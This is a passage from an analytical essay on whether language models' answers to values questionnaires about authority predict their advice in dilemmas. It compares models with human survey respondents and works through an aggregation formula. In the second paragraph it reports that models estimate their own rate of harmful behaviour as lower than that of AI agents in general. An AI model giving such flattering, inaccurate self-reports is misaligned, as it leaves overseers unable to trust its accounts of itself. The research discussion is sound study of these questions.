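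Most other authority items are about norms, such as what children should learn, so a failure of self-knowledge affects them less directly. A model could describe its values accurately and still mispredict its own behavior. But the result weakens the case for reading "I would" in a model's answer as information about that particular model, since the answer may be closer to a general description of how AI assistants behave.

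That picture is also flattering. Where a high rate was harmful, models' estimates of their own rate were about 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. The flattering answer is less obvious for questions about authority. Following a company's policy makes an assistant look dependable, but obeying an officer against its conscience makes it look dangerous, so the same bias could raise the score on one authority item and lower it on another.

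### The comparison with people

Defenders of the questionnaires can reply that people's general attitudes also predict single acts poorly. A woman who thinks all children should respect authority may still drive too fast and argue with her doctor. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) gives a small example. It turns ten topics from the cultural map into dilemmas, such as whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. Among 65 Vietnamese respondents, survey answers were significantly related to choices in the matching dilemmas for only six of the ten topics, even though a topic needed to pass just one of several tests to count.

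The same paper shows that a mismatch between survey answers and choices can mislead researchers who study models, even though the link is also weak in people. Three small open models made more secular and more self-expressive choices in the dilemmas than their direct survey answers had suggested, so a researcher relying on the survey would have overestimated how traditional they were. Llama also declined to answer 30% of the direct questions when its prompt contained a detailed national profile.

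The reply does explain why nobody should expect an authority score to predict what a model tells Julia about her boss. It works less well for a large set of dilemmas. The psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued in 1977 that attitudes predict behavior best when the two are equally general, so a broad attitude should predict a total over many acts much better than it predicts any one of them. If an attitude correlates at *r* with each of *k* acts, and the acts correlate at *ρ* with each other, its correlation with the total is:

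R = r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Suppose that the authority score correlates at only 0.2 with the advice in a single dilemma, and that advice in any two dilemmas correlates at 0.1. The score's correlation with the total over 60 dilemmas, R, is then 0.2 × 7.75 / √6.9, or about 0.59. Even with 16 models, a correlation that strong would be statistically significant about two times in three. Jung and colleagues added up 60 authority dilemmas and found no correlation close to that. A weaker link is still possible, but their result can't be explained by single acts being weak evidence.

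People and models also have different reasons for failing to act on their stated values. An employee who believes in speaking up may stay silent because she needs the job, and a teenager who respects his parents may miss curfew because he is enjoying a party. A model writing advice has no such stake in the outcome, so if it endorses obedience on a questionnaire and then tells the user to defy the boss, fear and temptation can't explain the difference. More likely, the two prompts triggered different patterns learned in training, or the boss in the dilemma didn't deserve the kind of obedience the questionnaire described.
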